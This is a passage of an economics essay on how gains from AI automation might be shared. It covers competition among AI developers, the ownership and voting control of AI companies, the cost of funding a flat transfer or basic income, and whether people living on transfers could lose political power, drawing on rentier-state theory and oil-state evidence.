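Competition could redirect the gains from replacing the Ohio accountant. Suppose her clients used to pay $60,000 a year for her work, and an AI model can do it with $15,000 of computing. If only one developer has such a model, it can charge nearly $60,000 and keep almost $45,000. If two developers have equally good models, each will undercut the other until the price is close to $15,000, and her clients will save almost $45,000. If the clients also compete with one another, they will have to pass the saving on to shoppers through lower prices.

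This assumes there are enough computers. If there are too few to do all the accounting clients want, the two developers will bid against each other for machines, and the cost of computing could rise from $15,000 towards $60,000. The $45,000 would then go to cloud providers, chip makers or whoever else owned the scarce input. Over time, high prices would encourage others to build chip factories and power stations, and the gain would go to customers or to the owners of something nobody could build more of.

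The price can't stay at $15,000, because that covers only the cost of running the model and leaves neither developer able to pay for training the next one. Some developers would drop out or merge until the remaining firms could charge enough to cover their training costs. A market with a few developers earning moderate profits seems more likely than a permanent monopoly or a market with no profits. A sudden research lead could still change that outcome, and competition would also fail if the remaining firms quietly stopped undercutting one another.

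Some companies would profit from several parts of the AI industry. Google sells its own models, designs chips, rents computers to Anthropic and owns Anthropic shares. If competition between developers drove down the price of models, Google might lose money on its own models and earn it back by renting out computers. So the profits could stay with a few large companies even if no independent developer became very profitable. A government that planned to finance a flat transfer by taxing only AI developers could then miss most of the profits.

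Stock-market investors expect Anthropic to earn much more than it does now. On the first day of trading, they valued the company at about $1.3 trillion, or about $1.8 trillion counting shares it has promised but not yet issued, according to Hindustan Times. Anthropic would need to earn $65 billion a year, about as much as Nvidia earned in one quarter, to give its owners a 5% return on $1.3 trillion from profits alone. Investors can be wrong, and the price also reflects the small chance of far larger profits.

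### Who owns the shares and who has the votes

Ownership of Anthropic is concentrated, though less so than control. After the listing, each of its seven founders holds about 3.2% of the Class A shares, the kind the public can buy, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Those shares give each founder 1.6% of the votes. A special share that the founders hold jointly carries another 50.1%, so the seven would have about 61% of the votes on general shareholder matters if they voted together.

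Other large owners have little influence through shareholder votes. Google and Amazon get shares that carry no votes while they hold them, according to thezvi. Ordinary investors do get votes, but many had trouble getting shares in the listing. Hindustan Times describes a Texan entrepreneur who asked for 200 shares and received four.

The founders could give away much of their wealth and remain in control. All seven have promised to donate 80% of their shares to charity, but the special share's voting power won't shrink as they donate. Dario Amodei also has the right to vote 4.6 million donated shares that belong to charitable funds, according to Financial Express.

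The Long-Term Benefit Trust's power to choose most of the board is the main check on Anthropic's founders. Because of that power, Nasdaq classifies Anthropic as a "controlled company", which exempts it from some governance rules. Anthropic uses this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that nominates directors, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. According to thezvi, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the trust can restrain the founders only as long as enough employees support it.

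Once most of the founders have gone, their special share will expire and the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms. An investor who bought a majority of the ordinary shares would then need several elections to replace the shareholder-elected directors.

Other AI companies divide ownership and control differently. Elon Musk largely controls SpaceX, which now includes the AI developer xAI. Before the merger, he held less than half of SpaceX's shares but well over half of its votes.

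When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its non-profit foundation received about 26% of the company and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Microsoft had about 27%, and investors and employees held the rest. Later fundraising will have reduced these percentages, but the foundation's power over the board doesn't depend on the size of its stake, so investors can own most of OpenAI without being able to choose who runs it. The foundation has a charitable purpose, but the public doesn't elect the foundation's directors.

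Alphabet, Google's parent company, has millions of shareholders, but its founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half of the votes through shares with ten votes each. Microsoft shares carry one vote each, and no shareholder has close to a majority. Its largest shareholders include fund managers such as Vanguard and BlackRock, which hold shares for savers and usually cast the votes themselves. A pensioner with money in an index fund might own a small piece of Microsoft but have no say in what it does.

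More people will own AI companies in this indirect way. Anthropic could soon join the stock indexes that many retirement accounts follow, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO*. Savers would then become part-owners without choosing to. But index funds spread the gains only among people with savings, in proportion to how much they have saved.

According to the Federal Reserve's accounts of household wealth, the richest 1% of American households have in recent years held about half of all household-owned company shares and mutual funds, while the poorer half have held about 1%. If shares in AI companies were spread the same way, an average household in the top 1% would receive about 2,500 times as much in dividends as an average household in the bottom half. These figures leave out shares held through workplace pension plans, which are somewhat more widely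 spread.

It therefore makes little difference to a household in the bottom half whether Anthropic, Google or Nvidia earns the profits. Many of the same wealthy families own shares in all three, and a household with no shares would get nothing from any of them unless the companies cut their prices or a government redistributed the money.

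## How much could a flat transfer pay, and how unequal would incomes be?

If a government taxed the owners of capital and shared the money equally, most people could end up richer than they are now but still have much lower incomes than the owners. An imaginary economy of 100 people shows how.

### An economy of 100 people

Before automation, the 100 people produce 100 units of output a year, and nobody gets a transfer. Workers receive 60 units in wages, which everyone shares equally, and owners of capital receive the other 40. One woman owns 40% of the capital, so she collects 16 units from it and another 0.6 in wages. The other 99 people own the rest of the capital. Including wages, they average 0.84 units each and together receive 83% of all income.

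Machines then take over most of the work, and output triples to 300. Labour income halves to 30, capital income rises to 270, and the woman now owns 80% of the capital. The government taxes capital income at 30%, which raises 81 units, and pays each person 0.81 units.

| | Before | After, without the transfer | After, with the transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average income of the 99 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.49 |
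| The owner's income | 16.6 | 216.3 | 152.3 |
| Share of all income going to the 99 | 83% | 28% | 49% |
| Owner's income compared with the others' average | 20 times | 256 times | 102 times |

Without the tax and transfer, the 99 would have almost the same income as before, because their extra capital income would only just replace their lost wages. With them, their average income rises by 77%, and the transfer makes up 54% of that income. Their share of total income still falls from 83% to 49%.

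Some of the 99 depend on the payment much more than others. A man with no capital gets 0.30 from work and 0.81 from the government, so the payment makes up 73% of his income. His income has nearly doubled from 0.60 before automation, but it would fall to 0.30 if the payments stopped.

How far the other 99 people fall behind depends on the tax rate. To keep their share of income at 83%, the government would have to tax capital income at about 78%, assuming the owner keeps investing as much as before. Growiec and colleagues point out that paying everyone the same amount does not by itself change how spread out incomes are. The gap narrows because the owner pays 65 of the 81 units collected in tax and gets back only 0.81.

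A transfer reduces wealth inequality even less. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) simulates an economy of 2,000 households. An income tax that paid for a UBI left the Gini coefficient for wealth at about 0.58, compared with 0.63 with no taxes or transfers. People who live on a basic income spend most of it, while owners can reinvest much of their after-tax income.

### Keeping up with growth

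Suppose output in the 100-person economy doubles again, to 600, and labour and capital income both double with it, but the payment stays at 0.81. The transfer's share of output halves, from 27% to 13.5%. The man with no capital receives 1.41 units in total, which is more than before, but his income falls from 37% of the average to 24%. If the payment had doubled too, he would receive 2.22.

How soon a frozen payment falls behind output depends on growth. At 2% a year, output takes 35 years to double, which gives a legislature plenty of time to raise the payment. At 18% a year, the rate in Korinek and Suh's wage-collapse scenario, output doubles in about four years. A payment that started at half the size but rose with output would catch up with the frozen one in that time and be twice as large four years later. In a fast-growing economy, the rule for raising the payment therefore matters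 at least as much as the opening amount.

Governments often link benefits to prices. Doing this with a flat transfer would protect recipients from inflation, which eroded the value of Iran's cash payments, but their incomes would still fall behind other people's as the economy grew. They would feel this gap most when competing with richer people for things in fixed supply, such as homes in city centres.

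Growiec and colleagues discuss linking a UBI to total output or to the amount of capital. The choice matters most while capital's share is still rising. In the example, output triples during automation but capital income rises almost sevenfold, so a payment tied to capital income would grow more than twice as much as one tied to output. The simplest rule is to pay out a fixed percentage of capital income every year. Payments would then rise in every boom but shrink in every slump, when a cut would most hurt people with no savings.

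Growiec and colleagues expect owners to lobby for a UBI that grows more slowly than output. If the payment in the example stayed at 0.81 while output doubled, the government could halve the capital tax to 15%, and the owner would keep an extra 64 units a year. If every increase in the payment needed a new law, she could prevent increases by persuading legislators not to pass one. Universal basic capital avoids this particular conflict, because dividends from shares tend to grow with profits.

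### What it would cost today

*When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (Nayebi, 2026) uses a benchmark of $12,000 a year for every American adult, a little less than each parent gets in the Ohio example. In 2024 that would have cost about $3.2 trillion, or 11% of gross domestic product (GDP).

Today's AI developers have far too little revenue to pay for the benchmark transfer, which costs about $9,400 per US resident. At the latest rates, Anthropic takes in about $68 billion a year and OpenAI about $50 billion, which together come to about $345 for each of some 343 million residents. Axios reported in September that OpenAI's figure was near $70 billion, which would raise the total to about $400 per resident. The transfer therefore costs 23 to 27 times the two companies' combined revenue.

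Most of that revenue is not available to share, because both companies spend more than they take in. Nvidia makes large profits, but if the government had taken all of them at the latest quarter's rate, each resident would have received about $760 a year.

These sums could change a lot in a few years. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about 13 times its revenue in the same period a year earlier, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. If the two developers' combined revenue doubled every year, it would match the cost of the benchmark transfer in about five years. Their profits would take longer to reach that level, and a tax would collect only part of them.

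### When AI profits could pay for it

Nayebi works out what would have to change before AI could fund the benchmark. The condition is

b ≤ Θ × (1 − c) × R

Here b is the cost of the transfer as a share of GDP. R is the income of AI and other automated capital, also as a share of GDP. The share c goes on running costs, and the public collects the share Θ of what remains, through taxes or public ownership. Nayebi derives R from a production function similar to the one used earlier for wages:

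R = (γα)^(1/σ) × (Aκ)^(1 − 1/σ)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for the United States |
|---|---|---|
| b | Cost of the transfer, as a share of GDP | 11% |
| Θ | Public share of automated capital's income, after running costs | 14.5%, the effective federal tax rate on company profits |
| c | Share of that income spent on computing, safety and compliance | 60%, based loosely on estimates for OpenAI |
| α | Share of tasks that machines can do | 42% |
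| σ | How easily some tasks can stand in for others | 0.66 |
| κ | Capital stock, in years of output | About 3.3 |
| A | General productivity | About 1.07 |
| γ | How productive AI makes machines at their tasks, where 1 means automation before AI | The unknown |

Nayebi calculates a required γ of 5.6, meaning AI would have to make machines 5.6 times as productive at the tasks they can already do. If the public collected a third of the income instead of 14.5%, the required γ would fall to 3.2. At the present rate of collection, a smaller transfer costing 5% of GDP would require a γ of 3.3. In this formula, each doubling of Θ, the share the public collects, cuts the required γ by 37%, whether from 15% to 30% or from 30% to 60%, so each added percentage point helps most when Θ is low.

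The multiples are unreliable, however, because they conflict with the condition they come from. At today's values, the public would collect 14.5% of the 40% left after costs, or 5.8% of automated capital's income. To raise 11% of GDP that way, the income would have to equal 190% of GDP, which is impossible. So no amount of AI progress could fund the transfer at the present collection rate and with such high costs. If the public collected a third of what remains after costs, automated capital would need to earn 83% of GDP, which is conceivable only after nearly complete automation. The production function also represents better AI oddly, because with the same machines and workers, a higher γ raises capital's share of output but lowers output itself.

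The condition is simple arithmetic and is useful even without the multiples. In the 100-person economy, a 30% tax on capital income worth 90% of output raises 27% of output. If running costs first took 60% of that income, the tax would raise only 10.8% of output, and the payment would fall from 0.81 to 0.32.

The 60% figure is probably too pessimistic for a whole economy. Much of what a developer spends on computing becomes income for cloud providers, chip makers and landowners, and a government can tax that income too. If c were zero and the public collected a third of capital income, capital income of 33% of GDP would be enough. Capital's share in rich countries has historically been in that range, so a government could in principle fund the benchmark without AGI.

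A flat transfer is hard to fund because governments already spend the taxes they collect. Automation would make it harder, because wage taxes would shrink along with wages, and taxes on capital would have to fund schools, hospitals and pensions as well as the transfer. The 100-person economy has none of these other expenses, so its payment of 0.81 is a high estimate.

### Does monopoly help or hurt?

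Nayebi also finds that the transfer becomes easier to fund when only a few firms sell AI, because they can charge more than their costs. This adds pure profit equal to θ/ε of output, where θ is the sum of the firms' squared market shares and ε is the percentage by which sales fall when prices rise by 1%. If ε is 1, four equal firms would make pure profit equal to a quarter of output. A government that collected a third of both this profit and automated capital's other income could then fund the transfer once that other income reached 58% of GDP, instead of 83%. With 25 equal firms, pure profit would be just 4% of output.

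Nayebi does not endorse monopoly, and warns that customers and governments could become dependent on a few suppliers. Nayebi advises building better ways to collect public revenue before competition shrinks the profits.

Jackson and Kanik (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*. In their model, one group of workers builds AI, and some of them could also work elsewhere. A second group, such as translators and customer-service staff, competes directly with AI. As in Restrepo's model, the cost of AI caps the second group's wages, so those wages fall as AI gets cheaper. The builders' wages rise because the AI industry and other employers compete for them.

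The paper's simplest example has equal numbers of builders and replaceable workers. Both groups earn 0.50 when AI first becomes worth using, and output is 1.00. Solving the equations for AI that has become four times as productive gives these results, before any taxes:

| | Competing AI firms | One AI firm |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.25 | 1.19 |
| Replaceable workers' income | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Builders' income | 1.00 | 0.72 |
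| Monopoly profit | 0 | 0.12 |

Without redistribution, translators would prefer the monopoly because it charges more for AI and sells less of it, so their wages fall less. But the higher price also keeps output lower. Under competition, the government could take 0.25 from the builders to restore the translators to 0.50, leaving the builders with 0.75, which is 50% more than they started with. Under monopoly, the same guarantee would leave the builders with about 0.57 if the government didn't tax profits, and about 0.63 if it taxed them at 50%. Jackson and Kanik conclude that, with redistribution, competition can leave every worker better off than monopoly.

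They also find that a tax on monopoly profit cannot by itself protect replaceable workers when AI is new. When AI is only slightly better than the workers it competes with, the monopolist sells little of it at a small margin, so its profit is tiny. But the lower price of AI already reduces the pay of every translator, including those who keep their jobs. When AI is 10% more productive than the level at which firms first adopt it, the entire profit would cover only about 5% of the lost wages. At four times the adoption level it would cover 77%, and only at about 5.9 times would it cover all of them. Until then, the government must also tax the builders to make up the difference.

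The two papers can both be right because they answer different questions. Nayebi asks how much a government can collect by taking a fixed share of AI income, and assumes that output stays the same when firms raise their prices. Jackson and Kanik account for the output that a monopolist holds back, and assume that the government can tax anyone who gains. A government that can tax only AI companies' profits will collect more when those profits are high, but one that can also tax highly paid engineers, chip makers and landowners does better with competition because output is higher.

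Competition therefore seems the better aim for a country with a capable tax authority. But Jackson and Kanik assume that taxes don't affect how much people work, and they don't consider whether the hope of monopoly profit speeds up AI development. After AGI, there might also be no human builders left to tax, though Jackson and Kanik point out that the same reasoning applies to the owners of any scarce input to AI, such as computing capacity, energy or land.

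In the same example, the tax rate on builders' wages can fall as AI improves if the government promises replaceable workers a fixed standard of living, but it must rise if the transfer is indexed to give them a fixed share of income. Keeping these workers at 0.50 under competition requires a 25% tax when AI is four times as productive, but only 19% when it is 16 times as productive, because the builders have become so much richer. Giving both groups equal incomes requires a 37.5% tax at the lower productivity level and 47% at the higher one.

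### When the AI belongs to another country

Everything so far assumes that the government can tax the owners. The leading AI developers are mostly American or Chinese, so most countries would pay foreign firms for the machines that replaced their workers.

Suppose British companies pay £100 million to the UK branch of an American developer. The branch pays its parent company a £95 million fee to use the model. British law treats the fee as a business cost, so the branch reports a profit of £5 million and pays £1.25 million in corporation tax. A 10% levy on its British revenue would raise £10 million.

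Wossnig's model simulates a country in this position. The foreign developer charges a markup on AI, which Wossnig sets at a quarter of the value that AI and office workers produce together. About 13% of the country's output then leaves every year as licence fees. Corporate tax collects almost none of it. A 15% tax on robots raises 1.5% of output, but the owners of the machines pay it, not the AI developer. A 10% levy on AI revenue raises 3.7% of output, and moving the developer's data centres abroad doesn't reduce this, because the levy depends on where the customers are.

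That 3.7% would pay for about a third of Nayebi's benchmark transfer. Adding the robot tax brings the total to 5.2%, which would cover less than half of it. A British couple who had lost their jobs might therefore receive much less than the couple in Ohio, even though the same AI replaced both couples.

The foreign developer can also end up owning about 70% of the country's capital stock if it reinvests its fees by buying local companies. The levy limits this share to about half. A 30% tax on the fees as they leave the country limits it to 40% if the government gives the money to residents, though most tax treaties cap such taxes at much lower rates. The 70% figure is an extreme case because it assumes that the developer can spend its income only on local assets. If the developer spends all the money on the country's exports instead, it buys no companies, but domestic investment is lower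 and output ends up roughly a quarter to a third lower.

The losses from foreign ownership of AI may not show up in inequality statistics. Wossnig reports a Gini coefficient for wealth of 0.54 when foreigners own the AI and 0.60 when residents do. The figure is lower under foreign ownership because the biggest winners live abroad. Growiec and colleagues describe the same effect, and note that foreign ownership also lowers total income at home.

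All these amounts depend on the markup, which Wossnig assumed rather than estimated. If the markup rises as AI spreads, the fees reach about a quarter of output, or nearly half in the most extreme version. The fees would shrink if competition drove the markup down. The ranking of the taxes is more dependable, since it stayed the same for every markup Wossnig tried between 10% and 40%.

Taxing the fees could also lead the developer to offer less AI in the country. Output could then settle about a fifth below its untaxed level, although the tax would still collect nearly the same share of output. Foreign governments may object too, and the United States has already fought similar taxes on its technology companies.

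## Why might people who live on transfers lose political power?

All these sums assume that a government wants to collect the money and goes on paying it out. Some writers doubt that it would, because people without work would have little to bargain with. They argue as follows:

1. Rulers and firms have needed ordinary people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
2. This need gave people leverage, because they could strike, emigrate, hide their income or refuse to fight.
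3. AI might do the work, generate the tax revenue and guard the state, so rulers and firms could manage without most people.
4. Most people would then have nothing to withhold.
5. Their income would depend on the goodwill of whoever paid it, or on a law that powerful people could change.

When the Ohio woman was an accountant, she and others in her profession could have stopped thousands of companies from filing their accounts on time by refusing to work. Now she minds children, and if she stops, only a few neighbours will notice. The argument concerns what she could do if somebody decided to cut her payment. It doesn't assume that the payment is small or that anyone means her harm.

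### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, the best-known recent version of this argument, Drago and Laine (2025) say that powerful organisations look after people because people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and because they can threaten an organisation's hold on power, by voting or rebelling. Governments pay for schools partly because educated citizens earn more and pay more tax. Technology companies do their engineers' laundry because a rival might otherwise hire them.

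A government that lives on oil gets no extra revenue from a better school. It only has to spend enough to get the oil out of the ground and to a port. Drago and Laine think AGI will be more like oil than like the steam engine or the computer, because it takes enormous capital to develop, a few organisations will probably control it, and those organisations won't need ordinary people in order to earn money from it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) summarises the idea that every industry could become like mining, because owners could produce wealth just by renting AI workers.

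Drago and Laine call the resulting loss of any incentive to invest in people the "intelligence curse." It could affect even jobs that customers want humans to do. Parents may prefer a human teacher, but the government would have no economic reason to fund the school. Drago and Laine expect this curse to be stronger than the one that afflicts oil states, which still need human soldiers and officials and have a reason to develop other industries because oil runs out.

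They support the point about soldiers with an example from ancient history. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite in chariots could fight with it, and that elite dominated the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large armies of ordinary men, and as those armies took over, power spread and economic inequality fell. AI weapons could reverse this if a few people could command them without an army's consent.

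Drago and Laine would also worry that the curse was taking hold if rich countries' sources of revenue began to look like those of oil states. According to *The Intelligence Curse*, taxes on companies made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil supplied about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. But Norway treats its citizens very well, so a high share of revenue from companies would show only that a government could manage without its people's taxes, not that it had begun to neglect them.

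Drago and Laine doubt that UBI will solve the problem. Governments have large debts, and the growth that could fund a generous payment may have to wait for general-purpose robots. A country that taxed its AI developers to pay for UBI might fall behind countries that didn't. It would also find it hard to include foreigners, so a person's income could depend on where they were born. Drago and Laine also cite *The Great Leveler*, a history that attributes past large reductions in inequality to total war, revolution, state collapse and pandemics, and almost never to deliberate political choice.

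But they don't reject transfers. They want governments to prepare a public wealth fund that must pay out a set percentage, or a constitutional duty to meet basic needs. Because they think institutions alone would not be stable, they also call for AI tools that keep people useful and for wide ownership of AI. They concede that people won't stay useful forever, so in the long run their plan depends on the democratic institutions they expect the curse to weaken.

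Drago and Laine's incentive argument explains why governments might invest less in people more convincingly than it explains why they might abandon them. A government that no longer needs engineers loses one reason to fund universities, but if it still faces elections, it has a strong reason to keep paying voters. Drago and Laine accept this, and say that democracy is probably necessary for escaping the intelligence curse. Their forecast is therefore best supported for dictatorships.

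### The older theory of rentier states

In 1970, the economist Hossein Mahdavy called Iran a "rentier state", meaning one whose government receives large, regular payments from abroad. *The Rentier State in the Arab World* (Beblawi, 1987) lists four features of such states: rent dominates the economy, it comes from abroad, few people produce it, and the government is its main recipient. In the Arab oil states Beblawi described, oil supplied more than 90% of government revenue but employed only 2% to 3% of workers.

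Beblawi argued that people who pay almost no tax demand less say in politics and receive public services as the ruler's favours rather than as something they have paid for. In the early 1950s, Kuwait's ruler had the state buy land from leading families at prices that had little to do with its market value, which gave those families a stake in the new state.

Drago and Laine mostly fear neglect, whereas the rulers Beblawi describes used generosity to secure loyalty. Both can happen. *Position* (2026), which proposes taxing AI by the token (the small unit of text that models process), claims that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Oman, where, as Drago and Laine acknowledge, the ruler used oil money to expand public services rapidly. The couple in Ohio could likewise be comfortable but have no influence.

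AI income doesn't fit Beblawi's definition neatly. He required rent to come from abroad, because domestic rent depends on a productive economy, and so on a class of productive people. American AI developers earn much of their money at home. But if machines produced nearly everything, a country could have a productive economy without a productive class, and Beblawi's reason for excluding domestic rent would no longer apply. Another difference is that AI income reaches companies before it reaches the government. Beblawi thought a few people who controlled such income could use it to take political power, unless the political elite took the income from them first.

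His account also raises a problem for the claim that work gives people leverage. Foreigners did much of the productive work in the Gulf states but had no political rights, while nationals had both those rights and the oil money. Kuwaitis could even sell their right to buy shares in new companies, using their citizenship certificates as proof. An employer who can easily replace a worker has little to fear from him, however useful the work is. So legal status can matter more than economic usefulness, and people who lost their jobs but remained citizens would not necessarily lose everything.

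Historians and political scientists also disagree about whether rulers' need for taxes created representative government. The usual account is that weak kings had to grant parliaments in return for money, but Boucoyannis (2015), in *No Taxation of Elites, No Representation*, argues that representation emerged where the state was already strong. If she is right, the government's continued ability to tax the owners of AI may matter more than the fact that the Ohio couple no longer pay income tax. The claim that state patronage makes people passive is old, but Hertog (2020), in *The rentier mentality, 30 years on*, notes that researchers had hardly tested it. This is one reason to look closely at the record of oil states and Alaska.

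### Why a promise to pay may not be enough

In the nineteenth century, many European elites gave the vote to poorer people who would then tax them, even though they could have kept the vote to themselves and bought off the poor with payments. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that a promise of future payments isn't credible if the people who make it can break it once the threat of revolution has passed.

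Suppose a country lasts two years. Its owners receive 100 units of income a year and everyone else receives nothing. In the first year, mass protests could overthrow the owners. A revolt would damage the economy but leave the majority with 60 units a year. Taxes could raise at most 65 units a year, because higher rates would shrink output too much.

The owners offer the protesters 65 units now and 65 next year. The total of 130 is more than the 120 the protesters would get from a revolt. But next year the protesters will have gone home, and if they can't organise again, the owners will keep everything. Protesters who foresee this will value the offer at only 65 and revolt.

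| What happens | First year | Second year | Majority's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revolt | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Owners promise to pay and keep their word | 65 | 65 | 130 |
| Owners promise to pay, but protests can't recur | 65 | 0 | 65 |
| Owners promise to pay, with a 50% chance of new protests | 65 | 30 on average | 95 |
| Owners give everyone the vote | 65 | 65 | 130 |

If protests recurred, the owners would have to pay 60 in the second year to prevent a revolt. If the probability of new protests is p, the promise is worth 65 + 60p, which reaches 120 only when p is about 92%. The promise is therefore credible only if the threat of protest is nearly constant.

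Giving everyone the vote solves the problem because the majority then sets next year's tax. The owners keep 35 units a year, which is much better for them than losing everything in a revolt. A law promising next year's payment would not solve the problem if the owners could repeal it.

Now suppose that AI-controlled police make revolt impossible. Any payment the owners make in either year is then a gift. If everyone already has the vote, the owners would weigh the tax that voters would impose against the cost of taking power. If the tax next year would be 65 units and taking power would cost 80, because workers would strike and soldiers would mutiny, the owners would leave democracy alone. If machines cut the cost of taking power to 30, the owners would gain 35 by taking it, but they would lose 10 if the tax were only 20. A larger transfer would help its recipients more but would also give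 the owners more reason to end democracy. Acemoglu and Robinson analyse coups in a similar way in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006).

The example treats the owners as a single group that cares only about money, but real owners have principles and rivals. A landlord might refuse to help AI developers abolish elections if he feared they would take his land next. Disagreements like this could protect everyone else for a long time, though nobody could count on them.

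*Position* recommends passing a tax on AI before governments lose their incentive to look after people. The two-year example supports acting early, while people can still strike, but it also suggests an early law isn't enough. If accountants and drivers won the $13,500 payment from Congress after a year of strikes, they couldn't strike again once machines had taken over their jobs. To block a repeal, recipients would need to have gained some lasting power before then.

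### Dependence when the money always arrives

If the economy grew enough, the owners' goodwill might be enough to sustain transfers. Nayebi's benchmark transfer would cost 11% of GDP today, but if output grew tenfold, the same payment would cost 1.1%. Even slightly generous owners might agree to that. Drago and Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that greed and competition between states have no natural stopping point, but they may be too pessimistic about a payment that costs so little. However, a payment that rose with output would still cost 11% of GDP.

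The philosopher Philip Pettit gives a reason to worry even if the money never stops. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that people are unfree if someone else could interfere with them at will, even if nobody does. He calls this domination. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes all day, but only while the master allows it, so he has to watch the master's mood and avoid giving offence.

Suppose an AI developer gave the Ohio couple $27,000 every year. They might hesitate to sign a petition against its new data centre, even if nobody had ever lost a payment for signing one. In Pettit's terms, the company would dominate them. If the money instead came under a law that they controlled on equal terms with other citizens, no one could stop it at will, and receiving it would not make them less free. Pettit has defended basic income because people with a secure income depend less on employers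 and relatives. His argument therefore favours payments that citizens control over ones that a company or ruler can withdraw.

Critics of Pettit such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think people's freedom depends on how likely interference is. On this view, a company that was certain to keep paying would leave the couple about as free as a constitutional guarantee would. But the couple can't know how reliable the company is, and its next owner may be less generous. If the company had a 1% chance of stopping the payments each year, they would have about a 26% chance of losing them at some point in 30 years. Both views therefore give reasons not to let a company decide whether the payments continue.

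### Do companies need customers?

Companies would not have to keep everyone's income up just to have buyers for their products, though people sometimes argue that they would. Suppose AI developers give people $100, and people spend it all on the developers' goods, which cost $60 to make. The developers get their $100 back but have used up $60 of resources, so they have in effect given the goods away. They would be $60 richer if they had kept the money and made nothing.

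Owners can also sell to one another. A robot maker can buy computing from an AI developer, which buys electricity from a power company, which buys robots. The owners can spend their profits on mansions, private security or rockets to Mars. Drago and Laine think that much of the economy could eventually run in loops like this without ordinary consumers. Companies in the AI industry already buy a great deal from one another. Anthropic, for example, has $895 billion of commitments. But many of the businesses that pay for AI still sell to the public.

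The argument that businesses need customers with money has some force while the economy is changing. A supermarket chain can't quickly turn its shops into rocket factories, so its owners would lose heavily if shoppers had no money. They might lobby for a transfer, especially one that AI developers paid for. That support would fade as investors moved their capital into producing what rich owners and other companies wanted.

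### The power to say no

Many advocates of UBI think it would make people more powerful. In *Real Freedom for All* (1995), Philippe Van Parijs argues that to be free, people need the means to do what they might want to do, as well as the legal right. Karl Widerquist's *Independence, Propertylessness, and Basic Income* (2013) describes freedom as the power to say no. People without property have to work for those who own it, and an unconditional income would let them refuse.

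If the Ohio man had received $13,500 a year while he was still driving, he could have turned down a dangerous route or stayed on strike for months. His employer would have had to respond because it needed a driver. Once a machine drives the van, he has no work to withhold. He has no leverage over whoever pays the transfer either, because refusing the money would hurt only him.

Transfers would still have some benefits. A wife could afford to leave a violent husband, and neither of them would have to please a rich relative. Recipients would have plenty of time for politics, and no boss could sack them for campaigning. Van Parijs's moral case would also still hold, because he bases it on an equal claim to wealth that people inherit rather than earn, not on recipients' usefulness. But having a good claim to the money would not give recipients a way to enforce it.

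The timing of a UBI therefore matters. If it started while firms still needed workers, it would strengthen people's bargaining position, which they could use to win more lasting protections. It would do much less if it started after strikes had stopped giving workers leverage.

### Pensioners

Pensioners live largely on transfers but have considerable political influence. Andrea Campbell's *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) found that older Americans became more politically active as Social Security, the public pension, grew. Poorer pensioners, who depend on it most, were especially active in defending it. This is strong evidence against the idea that living on government money makes people passive.

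Other recipients have done worse. In 1996, Congress ended the federal guarantee of cash support for poor families with children and set a five-year limit on federally funded benefits for most of them. These families were a small minority, and poor people are less likely to vote. A flat transfer would be more like Social Security, because nearly every voter would receive it or have a close relative who did.

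Pensioners can keep their political influence after they stop working, but they live in a country that still depends on other people's work. Many workers support public pensions because they expect to draw one, or because they would otherwise have to support their parents. The police officers and tax officials who carry out the government's decisions have parents too. The example of pensioners therefore doesn't show whether people would keep their influence if the state needed hardly any of its citizens.

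### Votes and courts

A vote counts the same whether the voter earns $200,000 or nothing. If nine in ten voters lived on the transfer, a party that promised to halve it would lose badly. This protection doesn't depend on the market value of labour, so it is the strongest of the replies if work disappears. It would fail if elections no longer decided who controlled the tax authority, the police and the army, or if a few owners could decide which candidates and arguments voters heard about.

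Votes also protect people better from sudden cuts than from slow ones. Polls showed that most Americans wanted to raise the federal minimum wage, but the US Congress left it at $7.25 an hour for more than 15 years after 2009 while inflation reduced what it could buy. A frozen transfer could also fall behind the economy without any sudden cut.

Courts can protect a payment only as far as the law allows. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the US Supreme Court ruled that workers who have paid into Social Security have no property right to their benefits, so Congress can cut them. A constitutional right to the transfer would be much safer, because repealing it would take another amendment, which normally requires two thirds of both houses of Congress and then three quarters of the states. A majority angry about the cost, or a wealthy group with allies in Congress, would rarely get that much support.

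Judges and voters rely on other people to carry out their decisions. If a president ignored a court order or cancelled an election today, workers might hold a general strike, officials might refuse to cooperate and soldiers might disobey. If machines did all of those jobs, the rights of people who live on transfers would depend heavily on who could give the machines orders, and on whether Congress or a court could overrule that person.

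## What happened where people have relied on a shared revenue?

Some governments have relied for decades on oil money that few of their citizens helped produce, and a few places have paid everyone a share of a common revenue. No state has yet been able to manage without most of its people, but these cases give some evidence about whether such money weakens democracy and whether the people who receive the money can protect it.

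### Oil and democracy

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) tested rentier-state theory using data from 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Until then, the theory had rested mostly on studies of single countries in the Middle East. Ross found that countries whose oil exports made up a larger share of their economy were less democratic five years later than countries with similar incomes, religions and political histories. On a democracy scale from 0 to 10, a country as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait lost about 1.5 points.

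Poor countries lost more than rich ones. Suppose a country of 20 million people finds a field that produces $10 billion of oil a year. Ross's model predicts a loss of 0.93 points if average income was $800 a year and 0.16 points if it was $8,000. He noted that large discoveries had no visible effect in Norway, Britain or the United States.

Exports of food and other farm products did not have this effect. Farming employs many people, so the result fits the idea that rulers listen more to people whose work they need. But farming also rarely produces large rents for the government, so the result also fits the simpler explanation that dictators benefit from any large sum they can spend as they like.

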